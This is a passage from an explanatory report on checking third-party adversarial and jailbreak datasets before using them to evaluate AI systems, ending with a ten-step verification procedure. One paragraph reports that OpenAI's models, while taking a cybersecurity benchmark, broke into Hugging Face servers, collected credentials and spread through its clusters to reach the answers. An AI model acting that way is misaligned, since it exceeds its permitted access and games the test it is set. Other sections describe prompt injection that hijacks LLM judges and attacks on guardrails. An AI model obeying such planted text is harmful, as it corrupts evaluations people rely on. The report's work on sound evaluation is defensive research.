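If the four results are independent, the margin of error with 200 prompts in each set is also about 11 points, so this would be borderline evidence. Equal scores on both sets wouldn't rule out contamination either. Training on reworded MuSR items also improved results on items the model had not seen, so a contaminated model might do just as well on paraphrases.

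Entirely new prompts are not copies of the old ones, but they can also differ from them in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap between public and new prompts was only 6.5 points. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause.

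That may be right, but Qwen3Guard may instead be weak against requests presented as research or business tasks, which made up about half of the new prompts. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the public group includes several hundred harmless conversations. If it does, the 91.0% partly reflects letting those conversations through, whereas a guardrail should have blocked 135 of the 145 new prompts.

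Evaluators can also compare a model's results on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest data its developer used. Worse results on the later items would suggest contamination. But people often design newer attacks to beat newer models, so those attacks may succeed more often even without contamination. A recent file may also contain old prompts, as the repackaged copy of HackAPrompt described earlier does, and a developer may continue safety training after the stated cutoff. Goehausen and Sousa say that public prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly appear" in the training data of modern detectors, but they don't measure this and leave testing with post-cutoff attacks to future work.

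### When the training data are closed

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data. Outsiders can sometimes show that such a model is contaminated, for example when it completes a canary string, but they can't rule contamination out. A model that passes every available check may still have been trained on a translation or loose paraphrase of the dataset.

The developer can search the data, but the usual filters miss most reworded copies, and outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. The Olmo team's filter did not keep the ZebraLogic copies out of the training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues could find them only because the data were open. Similar mistakes in closed data would probably stay hidden.

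Public attack prompts can also reach a developer indirectly. Users may paste them into a chatbot, and the developer may later train on those conversations without knowing that the prompts came from a benchmark. The developer could then sincerely say that it never trained on the dataset file, even though it had trained on prompts the file contains.

### Keeping a test unseen

A dataset's maker can publish the prompts but withhold the labels. Evaluators submit their system's answers and receive a score. The dataset stays mostly open because anyone can still read the prompts, but outsiders can no longer check the labels for mistakes. Withholding labels can work when testing a filter that must separate attacks from harmless prompts that resemble them, but it is useless for a list of harmful requests, because the correct response to each is already known to be refusal.

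Repeated scoring also reveals the labels. If only two labels are possible, someone who changes one answer and resubmits can tell from the score which label is right. With exact scores, $n+1$ submissions are enough to recover $n$ labels, so organizers need to limit how often anyone can submit.

A private split keeps its prompts secret. A dataset with both a public and a private split, such as FORTRESS, also allows a contamination test. If the same people wrote both splits in the same way, a model that does much better on the public one has probably trained on it or on something similar.

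Keeping the prompts private reduces openness much more, because outsiders can't look for invalid items, wrong labels or an unfair choice of prompts. Le and colleagues used a private set of 929 prompts to compare their own detection method with others. The version they deployed scored higher than every outside detector they tested, but readers can't check whether the choice of prompts favored it. The prompts may also not stay secret, since testing a hosted model means sending them to its developer, who may be able to keep them, depending on the terms of service.

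Organizers who renew a test regularly can publish every edition in full. Beyer and colleagues propose new test sets about once a quarter, along with fixed, separate portions for training and testing. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the work. It runs existing attacks on four small open models, selects the prompts that work on the most models, and uses the same selection to test every other model. Its most effective version succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench. This difference does not measure contamination, because the method selects prompts for their success.

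Choosing the most successful prompts made the test slightly worse at telling models apart. It clearly separated 71.1% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for HarmBench. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the best prompts for each harmful request in turn, the success rate fell to 73.3%, but the test separated 84.4% of pairs.

A new edition of the dataset may also differ less from the old one than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues started from 200 HarmBench requests, and unless someone replaces these, a new edition only disguises them in new ways, so a model trained to refuse them could keep an advantage.

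Scores from different editions also cannot be compared directly unless evaluators rerun older models on each new edition, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn those models. Organizers could instead reuse a small private set of prompts in every edition, which would make the editions comparable but the benchmark somewhat less open.

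## Can downloaded test data be tampered with or cause harm?

Most of the faults described so far come from accidents in copying and editing. But people can also change a dataset on purpose, and some datasets harm the evaluator who opens or stores them. Attackers have already used datasets to run code on other people's computers. Researchers have shown only that other kinds of tampering are possible, which is much weaker evidence that they happen.

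### Links whose content changes

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Their makers don't distribute the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so every user downloads them from the original websites. A website's owner can replace a picture at any time without the list changing. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, someone else can register it and put new files at the old addresses.

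Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how cheaply an attacker could exploit this in ten training datasets. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled more than that, but less than 1%, of each of the ten datasets. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which doesn't quite match its table.) The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset and, over six months, logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

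They then looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in one dataset, which belonged to a reseller and returned an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, although a sensitive comparison flagged about 183 million of its 408 million images as different from the originals after less than a year. The changes they looked into had ordinary causes, such as a domain being up for sale.

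The cost figures don't apply to test sets. A tiny share of bad training images can cause a model to make a specific mistake. In the same study's simulation, 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. But a test score is an average, so replacing 0.01% of the items changes it by at most 0.01 percentage points. To change it by 5 points, an attacker would have to control at least 5% of the items. This would be realistic only for a small test set that took many of its pictures from one abandoned website.

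Ordinary changes to linked content can still affect test data. If a link that once led to a cat now leads to an advertisement, the label is still "cat", and every model that describes the new picture correctly is marked wrong. Two evaluators who download the same list a year apart may get different scores for the same model. This problem mostly affects collections of natural photographs or web pages, because images with precisely chosen pixel changes are normally distributed as files rather than links. Hashes would reveal a changed image, but only if someone checks them. Two of the older datasets included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the download programs written by third parties ignored them.

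Datasets built from regular snapshots of a public site have a related weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot program will reach a page can edit it just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep the edit permanently. The same could happen to a test set that its maker refreshes from a wiki or forum on a known schedule.

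### Edited labels and hand-picked items

Someone who publishes a dataset, or an edited copy of one, can favor a particular system without controlling any websites. Suppose two filters each classify 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly. They disagree on 100 prompts, and each classifies 50 of those correctly. Reversing the labels on the 50 that only the second filter got right raises the first filter's accuracy to 95% and lowers the second's to 85%. This changes only 5% of the labels, and an evaluator who noticed a few of the changes would probably assume they were careless mistakes.

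Deleting items can have a similar effect, even if every label is correct. Suppose two models each fail on 300 of 1,000 attack prompts, and 90 of these failures are on the same prompts. Only the first model fails on the other 210 prompts in its 300. If someone deletes half of those 210, 895 prompts remain. The attack success rate is then 195/895, or about 22%, for the first model and 300/895, or about 34%, for the second, although both rates were 30% on the full set.

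Honest selection can distort scores even more. For example, the 95 published competition attacks had all failed on the closed models. The organizers explained their selection, which a dishonest dataset maker would not do.

Deliberate cases of this kind are hard to identify. The search for changed links would not have found them because it compared images, not labels. Wrong labels that consistently help one product are suspicious, since honest mistakes should hurt it about as often. If someone deletes prompts, however, there are no labels left to check.

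### Files that run code

Opening a dataset can also harm the user's computer. For years, some datasets on Hugging Face came with a loading script, a short program that converted unusual files into a standard form. An older version of Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* explains that the software library downloaded and executed this script if a dataset had one. Anyone who loaded such a dataset was therefore running code from a third party they might not know.

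Hugging Face withdrew support for dataset loading scripts in stages. Its online preview stopped working for datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* describes a stage when the library ran scripts only if the user explicitly allowed it. Version 4.0.0 of the library removed script support.

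This makes evaluators safer but breaks some older benchmarks. In another forum thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user's dataset no longer loads, and someone suggests installing an earlier version of the library. Doing so fixes the error but brings back the risk. An evaluator who installs the original software versions to reproduce an old result may take the same risk without realizing it.

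*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 9 malicious loading scripts among more than 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face, or about one in 20,000, and 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. The attacks included stealing passwords and taking remote control of the user's machine. These counts are minimums because the scan could have missed malicious code it couldn't recognize.

The most serious documented case came after the library had dropped scripts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's own processing servers in July 2026. It exploited a loader that still accepted remote code and a weakness in the handling of a dataset's configuration file. The intruder, an automated system of AI agents, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to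 OpenAI, the intruders were its own models, which were taking a public cybersecurity benchmark and had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions.

Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had altered its public datasets or models, so the incident gives no reason to doubt benchmark files downloaded at the time. The second weakness was in how software handled a configuration file, which shows that a dataset can be dangerous even if it contains no script.

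Some file formats carry a similar risk. Python's pickle format, which many older machine learning files use, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. People who make adversarial images may save them in pickle-based files to keep unrounded pixel values. Formats such as CSV, JSON and Parquet store only data, so opening them should not run any code unless the program that reads them has a flaw.

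Recent reports of malicious uploads mostly concern models, but evaluators often download models from the same site to use as targets or judges. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The title's "victims" is too strong, since one person can download a file several times and may never run the harmful part. This rate is far lower than in 2024, but the two scans looked for different things, so the drop doesn't show that the site has become safer. Two of the models had malware hidden in their files from the start, but the uploader only later added the text asking users to run it, so an earlier check for suspicious text could have found nothing.

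Popularity doesn't guarantee that a download is safe either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI release that HiddenLayer identified in May 2026. The repository copied the original's description almost word for word and showed over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated both numbers. An evaluator who picks the most downloaded copy of a benchmark relies on figures that can be faked in the same way.

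### Text that influences the judge

Evaluators often use a language model to sort, label or grade adversarial text, and the text can influence that model. For example, a model asked whether the recipe page described earlier contains a prompt injection might obey the hidden line, end its answer with "banana" and never give a verdict.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defenses across 13 models. They started with deliberately bad answers to tasks such as translation, programming and mathematics, checked by hand that the answers were bad, and then altered each one to mislead the LLM judge. An attack worked if the judge scored the altered answer higher than the original or, in a second test, preferred it to a good answer.

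The judges were vulnerable in both tests. The most protective defense, which splits the text into different tokens before the judge reads it, also made the judge considerably worse at grading ordinary answers. Having a language model screen each answer first was a better compromise, but it required an extra model call for each answer. Reasoning models were not consistently harder to fool. The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affected how vulnerable it was, so a judge that resisted attacks in one benchmark may not in another. Alibaba Cloud's commercial judging service resisted the standard attacks, but text optimized against it and followed by a long ending raised its scores substantially.

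In these experiments, whoever wrote the answer wants a better grade. The text in a jailbreak dataset is usually meant to fool the target model, and the judge sees it only if the evaluator passes it along or the target repeats it. The effect on an attack success rate is therefore harder to predict, since a confused judge might count a refusal as a success or overlook a harmful reply. The risk is probably greatest with datasets that include stored replies, because these reach the judge exactly as someone uploaded them. A hash can't detect the problem, because the misleading text is part of the genuine file. Images can mislead a judge too, as when altered figures raised an AI reviewer's scores.

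A judge model may also refuse to process the data. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the logs of the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, and the company had to use an open-weight model on its own servers. Someone grading jailbreaks with a hosted model could run into the same problem. If the scoring program records blocked requests as "not harmful", the target will look safer than it is, especially since the most dangerous replies are the most likely to be blocked.

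### Illegal and harmful content

Storing a dataset can get an evaluator into trouble even if they never run anything in it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer, after he uploaded a widely cited dataset to his Google Drive. He didn't know it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His report to a child safety organization led to the dataset's removal, but he could not get into his accounts for months.

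The dataset was NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, which developers use to build and test nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection analysed it and confirmed that it contained several images of child sexual abuse and exploitation. Academic papers had cited NudeNet without the problem coming to light. NudeNet is not an adversarial dataset, but any large collection of images from the web carries this risk. Distributing a dataset as a list of links adds to the risk, because a new owner of one of the domains could put an illegal image there. A single illegal image is enough to cause harm, even though it would barely change a benchmark score.

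Text datasets more often contain material that is legal to hold but open to misuse. The 940 replies marked as successful jailbreaks in JailbreakBench's public repository include defamatory articles, phishing instructions and scripts for manipulating people. Chu and colleagues found no warning or access restriction on the repository, although the JailbreakBench paper discusses ethics. Of the 31 benchmarks they examined, only 6% had suitable ethical guidance in their repositories. They describe repositories without such safeguards as unguarded attack resources.

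That description may exaggerate the danger. The replies came from four older models, the most capable being GPT-4, and Wu and colleagues' tool rejected about half of the recorded successes it rechecked. Adding a warning would still take little effort.

Scale AI released similar data more cautiously. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, collected 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreaks that people had carried out over several messages. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. Before release, the team removed the models' replies and filtered out sensitive and export-controlled material. Researchers must apply for access, and the license forbids commercial use. The team argued that publication added little risk because many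 other handwritten jailbreaks were already in circulation.

The 940 items are harmful replies and the 2,912 are prompts, so the two releases are not directly comparable. The reason to restrict replies is more obvious, since they may contain harmful information, while a prompt is useful to an attacker only if it still works on some model. But outsiders need the replies to check a benchmark's labels. Wu and colleagues could question JailbreakBench's recorded successes only because the replies were available. Scale's dataset leaves them out, so readers have to trust the original verdicts. Without the replies, the conversations are also harder to rerun, since a person's third message may refer to something the model said in its second reply.

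Requiring an application for access also has drawbacks. A dataset's maker can turn down a critic or stop answering requests, and an AI company may need separate permission under the license to test its own product. The requirement also gives limited protection, because a single approved user could copy the prompts into an open collection. For most jailbreak data, a reasonable compromise is to publish the prompts and verdicts openly and give the replies to researchers who apply. Replies with detailed help for serious crimes are better kept out of any general release, even though fewer people can then check the labels.

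## How can a dataset be verified before use?

An evaluator can find many of the faults described so far before relying on a dataset. The ten steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that the evaluator can reject a bad file early.

| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the original release | Who first published the items, and how they described them | Whether the description is true |
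| 2. Record the version and content hash | Whether two people have the same files | Whether the files are correct or harmless |
| 3. Open the files in isolation | Whether they try to run code or reach the internet | Whether they would behave the same way elsewhere |
| 4. Compare counts and fields with the paper | Missing, extra or renamed parts | Changes that leave the totals alone |
| 5. Remove duplicates | How many distinct items there are | Whether those items cover the attacks that matter |
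| 6. Measure the perturbations | The smallest budget that would allow them | Which attempts the maker threw away |
| 7. Inspect a random sample | A likely upper limit on the share of bad items | Which of the other items are bad |
| 8. Run controls | Whether familiar models get the results they should | How the target would do against new attacks |
| 9. Regenerate a subset | Whether the supposed settings give similar results | Whether the maker used exactly those settings |
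| 10. Decide and report | Which claims the evidence supports | Anything the first nine steps left open |

Suppose an evaluator wants to test an image classifier and finds 2,000 altered photographs on a hosting site. A spreadsheet gives each one's correct label as a number from 0 to 999, but the page doesn't list the attack, the source model or the maximum perturbation size.

### The release, the version and the files

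Searching for an unusual file name, or for the exact text of a few prompts, may turn up an older copy of a dataset with better documentation and a license. In the example, the file names lead to a folder on a university group's page, posted two years earlier. According to a short note there, the folder holds 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each altered to fool "a standard network". The evaluator writes to the group and gets no reply. The folder is the oldest copy the evaluator can find, but it may not be the original.

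A good dataset page gives users details to check the file against. *PromptShield* (Rahman, Mondol et al., 2025) describes a collection of prompts labeled benign, suspicious or malicious. Its dataset page gives a version number and reports that the team kept 3,000 of 4,000 prompts. Each row has three annotators' labels, the majority label, the type of attack and a short reason. Users can count the rows, recompute the majority labels and calculate how often the annotators agreed, which the page doesn't give. All three annotators can choose different labels, and the page has no rule for such ties. It also doesn't name the source of the 4,000 prompts. The description ends with a request to write it in LaTeX, apparently meant for a chatbot, so nobody seems to have proofread it closely.

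The evaluator next records the download date, the version and a content hash for each file. Hashing each file is more useful than hashing a compressed folder, because compressing the same files again can change the folder's hash.

The hash should also cover the data itself. Goehausen and Sousa compute theirs from the contents of their "loader" files and a cap on the number of samples. If those files are scripts that fetch prompts from the web, the hash would stay the same even if someone changed the prompts. As Kozłowski points out in the radiology audit, matching checksums show only that two objects are identical, so a separate check has to show that they are the right objects.

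In the third step, the evaluator opens the files on a virtual machine with no internet access, passwords or private data, and keeps remote code execution disabled. The files could still be malicious even if nothing suspicious happens, because some harmful code runs only after a delay or on certain systems. The example download contains only PNG images and a CSV file, so the risk is low.

### Counts, copies and changes

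The next step is to compare the number of rows, the column names and the range of labels with the paper or other documentation. These details are often hard to find. Chu and colleagues found that only 61% of the 31 safety benchmarks they examined came with a guide to the data.

Published totals can be checked against each other even when the labels are secret. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced the Deception Benchmark, which the company released in September 2026. Models must decide which of its 14,822 code samples have a real security flaw. The safe samples contain an apparent flaw and a protection that makes it harmless. AWS scores 9,695 of the samples and mixes in 5,127 unscored ones, and these two counts add up to the published total.

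AWS withholds the labels, but anyone can work out the share of scored samples that are flawed, $v$. For each model, AWS publishes the accuracy, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of real flaws that the model misses. These figures must satisfy

$$\text{accuracy}=v(1-\text{FNR})+(1-v)(1-\text{FPR}).$$

When AWS asked Claude Opus 5 directly for a verdict, the three figures were 77.3%, 41.5% and 5.2%, which gives a $v$ of about 52%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 3.3 70B give the same share, so these parts of the table are consistent. The text is less reliable, because AWS writes that models asked directly catch "up to 95 percent" of real flaws, when about 95% is the lowest figure in the table. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* more accurately reports that the models found nearly all of them.

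In the example, the spreadsheet has 2,000 rows, as the university note says it should, and every label is between 0 and 999.

Exact duplicates are easy to find because they have the same content hash. To find near-copies of prompts, Goehausen and Sousa cut each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters. They then compare the two sets of pieces, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

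Goehausen and Sousa group prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more. Replacing one five-letter word in the middle of a 100-character prompt changes 9 of its 96 overlapping five-character pieces, which gives a similarity of 87/105, or 0.83. The same edit to a 60-character prompt gives 47/65, or 0.72, so the method would miss it. An evaluator with a file of short requests should use a lower threshold and read the matches. Goehausen and Sousa also look for near-identical prompts with conflicting labels in different datasets. These conflicts show that at least one label is wrong or that the datasets define an attack differently.

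Altered photographs need another rule, because two attacks on one photograph produce two different files. The evaluator in the example deletes 60 exact copies and finds that 40 photographs appear in two altered versions. The evaluator keeps both versions but counts the photograph as correctly classified only if the model gets both right, since robust accuracy depends on the worst change. This leaves 1,900 photographs to score.

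The file names include ImageNet's own numbering, so the evaluator can find the originals and subtract them from the altered images. In each of 1,850 photographs, the largest change to any color value is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The other 50 show differences above 100 because their cropping doesn't match the originals, so the evaluator sets them aside. Many values in the 1,850 changed by the full 8 and others by less, which suggests PGD with a budget of 8/255.

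### How many items to inspect

Some faults become clear only when a person looks at the items. In the example, the first few labels look wrong. A photograph of a fire engine, for instance, has the number that the classifier's software uses for a goldfish. The maker had numbered the classes in a different order, which the range check could not detect. The evaluator converts the numbers and then draws a random sample.

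If a share $p$ of all items is bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 items with no errors, the limit is 2.95%, or about 3%. A quick approximation is $3/n$. To find the sample size for a chosen limit, solve for $n$ instead:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

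For a limit of 1%, the calculation gives 298.1 items, so the evaluator must inspect 299. The table also gives the sample size needed to allow for one error.

| Upper limit on bad items | Sample size with no errors | Sample size with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The evaluator should choose the sample size before inspecting any items. Someone who keeps adding items until the result looks good will end up with a limit on the error rate that is too low. For a small file, the table calls for slightly more items than necessary, because each inspected item is a noticeable part of the whole. In a file of 2,000 items, finding no errors in a sample of 277 is enough to rule out 20 or more bad items at the same level of confidence.

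The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of wrong labels, the limit after reviewing 100 items and finding no faults rises from 3% to about 3.7%. Reviewers will probably catch more if they write down their own answer before seeing the label.

A random sample can miss a small group of bad items. If one contributor supplied 2% of a merged file and got every label wrong, a sample of 100 would include none of that person's items about 13% of the time. It therefore helps to inspect a few items from every source as well, and to leave these extra items out of the calculation.

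The evaluator in the example inspects 300 of the 1,850 photographs and finds six wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 2%, and the upper limit is about 4%.

### AWS's label checks

AWS describes a more thorough process for the Deception Benchmark. Several reviewers re-examine each label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the label. If they disagree, someone weighs the original reasoning against the objection, and people review any unresolved cases. AWS repeats the process until independent reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples, and aims for fewer than 1% to remain in dispute after human review.

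AWS always moves a sample with a disputed label to the unscored group rather than correcting the label, so a mistaken objection removes one sample from scoring but cannot add a wrong label. The rule is sensible, but it probably makes the scored code less ambiguous than the code that security teams review. It also can't remove a wrong label that all the reviewers accept, which could happen if they share a misconception.

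In a final check, people reviewed 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no label errors. By the same arithmetic, up to about 3% of the labels could still be wrong, or roughly 286 of the 9,695. If 1% were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 37% of the time, so this review alone can't show that the error rate is below 1%. Reviewing another 199 samples would have added little work to a process that involved 14,822 samples and tens of billions of tokens.

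The final check matters because AWS built the benchmark by testing samples on leading models, making them harder and dropping those that a model got right easily. This kind of selection can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a model gives the true answer 90% of the time. Keeping only the samples where the model's answer differs from the label leaves about 99 correctly labeled samples and 9 wrongly labeled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 8.3%. AWS's reviews may have removed most such errors, but users can't check this by drawing their own sample, because the labels are private.

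### Control runs

In a control run, the evaluator tests something whose result is largely known in advance. A surprising result then suggests a fault in the data, the files or the scoring. For altered images, four controls are especially useful:

- **Clean counterparts** are the original photographs. Every model in the test should classify them about as well as it usually does.
- **The source model** should fail on nearly every item if the maker kept only successful attacks.
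- **A weak model**, such as an ordinary classifier with no defense, should do clearly worse on the altered images than on the clean ones.
- **A strong model**, such as an adversarially trained classifier with a good record on RobustBench, should lose much less accuracy.

The evaluator in the example doesn't know the source model, so the practical approach is to try common ones. Two versions of ResNet-50 get 38% and 45% of the altered images right. The results for a third version, the other controls and the target model are below.

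| Model | Clean photographs | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, third version | 100% | 0.4% |
| VGG-16 (weak) | 88% | 41% |
| Adversarially trained classifier (strong) | 74% | 71% |
| Target | 90% | 78% |

The third ResNet-50 is almost certainly the source model, or at least the model the maker used to select the images. Nothing else would easily explain a perfect score on one set and a near-zero score on the other. The few images it still classifies correctly may have lost part of their adversarial perturbation when the maker saved them.

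The perfect clean score also means the maker dropped every photograph whose label didn't match this ResNet-50's prediction. This may have removed some wrong labels, but it makes all the clean scores higher than on ordinary photographs. The weak and strong models behave as expected.

Other results would have pointed to specific problems.

| Control | Unexpected result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
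| Clean counterparts | Accuracy near chance | The labels use a different numbering, or the code prepares the images wrongly |
| Clean counterparts | Accuracy well below the published figure | Many wrong labels, damaged files or unusually hard photographs |
| Source model | Many altered images classified correctly | Someone compressed or resized the files, the model is a different version, or its identification is wrong |
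| Weak model | Almost no loss of accuracy | The attack was weak, works only on its source model, or did not survive saving |
| Strong model | A loss as large as the weak model's | The changes exceed the supposed budget, hide the object or came from an attack on a defended model |

Several explanations usually remain, and a second control can often distinguish between them. If the source model gets many altered images right and the measured changes are smaller than 8 levels almost everywhere, compression is a more likely explanation than a mistake about the model. If every model gets the same item wrong in both versions, its label is worth checking.

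For jailbreaks, the clean counterparts are the same requests without the jailbreak. The weak model would be one without safety training, and the strong model one that resisted similar attacks in an independent test. If the weak model refuses most of the prompts, the judge may be mistaking confused answers for refusals. If the strong model fails on nearly all of them, the requests may be harmless. Any of these models could have been trained on the prompts, so contamination needs a separate test.

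Evaluators can also check the scoring without using a model, by scoring an empty reply and a fixed refusal. Both should produce an attack success rate of zero. The keyword rule described earlier would fail this test, since an empty reply contains no refusal phrase and would be counted as a successful attack.

A simple control for a filter is to flag every prompt. Goehausen and Sousa report a related control, in which they shuffled the labels at random and scored Gate's decisions against them. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are real attacks, was still 84.44%. Flagging every prompt would have given exactly the same score, because about 73% of the prompts were attacks. Without the control, someone who saw an F1 score of 84% on this collection might think the filter was fairly good.

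The result also casts some doubt on the control. Gate normally flags about as many prompts as there are attacks, which should give an F1 score of about 73% with shuffled labels. The score of 84.44% suggests that the test used a version of Gate that flagged every prompt, so the test doesn't show much about Gate's ordinary decisions.

### Regenerating a subset

If the first eight steps suggest particular settings, the evaluator can test them by regenerating some of the images. In the example, the evaluator picks 100 of the 1,850 photographs at random and attacks the third ResNet-50 using PGD with a budget of 8/255. All 100 new images fool that model. The target classifies 80 of them correctly, compared with 77 of the stored versions, so the supposed settings are at least roughly right. Other settings may also fit, since a different number of PGD steps could have produced much the same result.

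A large gap would have suggested a difference in how the images were made or stored. If the target got only 50 of the new images right, the maker's attack was probably weaker than the evaluator's, or the stored files had lost some of their effect. If it got 95 right, the maker may have used a method designed to transfer between models.

When regenerating the dataset, the evaluator can also attack the target directly. Suppose the target classifies only 6 of 100 images correctly under PGD aimed at it. The 78% it scored on the stored images was a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy, apart from any wrong labels, but a very loose one. The direct attack takes more work and may require many queries if the model is closed, but without it the evaluator might have considered the target fairly robust.

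To check a file of jailbreak prompts, the evaluator can rerun the attack named in the file on a few of the plain requests. If no attack is named, the evaluator can still rewrite some of the prompts for the target model.

### Full use, failures only, or rejection

To report overall scores on a dataset and compare models by them, an evaluator needs to know enough about the attack to say what the scores measure. An evaluator can still use a dataset with large gaps in its record to find failures, because each failure can be checked on its own. The evaluator should reject the dataset if even its failures can't be trusted.

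| Decision | Evidence that would justify it | What it would take in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | Known origin and settings, few bad items, expected control results and a successful regeneration | The university group supplies its code, settings and number of attacked photographs, and a rerun gives similar images |
| Finding failures only | Some settings or selection rules still unknown, but clean counterparts and reliable labels | The results described so far |
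| Rejection | Many wrong labels, failed controls with no explanation, illegal content or no permission for the intended use | 45 wrong labels in the sample of 300, or no model that does worse on the altered images |

These limits depend on the purpose. An error rate of up to 4% is acceptable for finding failures, but not for ranking two models that score 78% and 80%.

In the example, the evaluator still doesn't know how many photographs the maker attacked before keeping these, so the score can't be extended to the photographs the maker left out. Models that resemble ResNet-50 would also look worse than they should. The evaluator should therefore use the file only to find failures.

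The target classifies 240 of the photographs correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, few enough to check by hand. If five have doubtful labels, the evaluator can soundly report, regardless of who made the images, that changes of at most 8 levels per color value made the target misclassify the other 235.

Even full use would not justify calling the target robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe withstanding attacks that were not adapted to a defense as "necessary but not sufficient", and consider such tests of very limited use. That judgment is fair for claims of robustness, but not for the other uses described earlier. They also point out that a defense's claims are often impossible to disprove without a stated threat model. The same problem applies to a benchmark score reported without one.

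### Published checklists

None of the best-known checklists covers this whole procedure, mainly because most of them are written for people who build benchmarks. Chu and colleagues recommend that builders specify software versions, provide a small working example, write installation and data guides, add ethical warnings, and periodically check that everything still runs. A repository could follow all six recommendations and still contain wrong labels or useless attacks. The list would help most with the fourth and ninth steps, where a missing guide or a broken script can delay the work by days.

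*BetterBench*, published in 2024 by Anka Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues, is broader. It scores benchmarks on 46 practices, from design to retirement. The scores are useful for comparing candidates, but a high score mostly reflects good design and documentation, and can't show that a downloaded copy is complete or unaltered.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes closer to the control runs. It covers whether only an agent with the intended ability can solve a task, and whether the scoring detects real success. Zhu and colleagues found that the well-known benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Their checklist is for tests of AI agents, so it has no steps like measuring perturbations or finding the source model.

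Official guidance is newer and less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, presented a first draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analyzing and reporting the results. In August, NIST published an even more general draft on planning whole assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

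In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the January draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Like the ten steps, the paper is for evaluators who use other people's tests. It advises them to inspect items by hand where possible, consider contamination, begin with small runs and compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends checking that early results roughly match published scores, which is similar to running a strong model as a control.

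But the guidance explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and gives no sample size for inspecting items. Its advice on splitting the data also needs adapting. It suggests using a few items for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting the test, and 20% to 30% for the final result. An evaluator who has nothing to adjust can use nearly all the items for the final result. One who adjusts something, such as the judge's instructions, should exclude the items used for that adjustment from the reported score.

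### What a paper should disclose

A paper that relies on a third-party adversarial dataset should give readers at least the following information:

- the page the data came from, the download date, the version, the content hashes and the license, with the original release and its maker if known
- each attack setting, marked as stated by the maker, inferred by the evaluator or unknown
- the exact list of items used, and how many items the evaluator removed for each reason
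- the size of the inspected sample, the number of errors found and the resulting upper limit
- the results of the controls, including any that were unexpected
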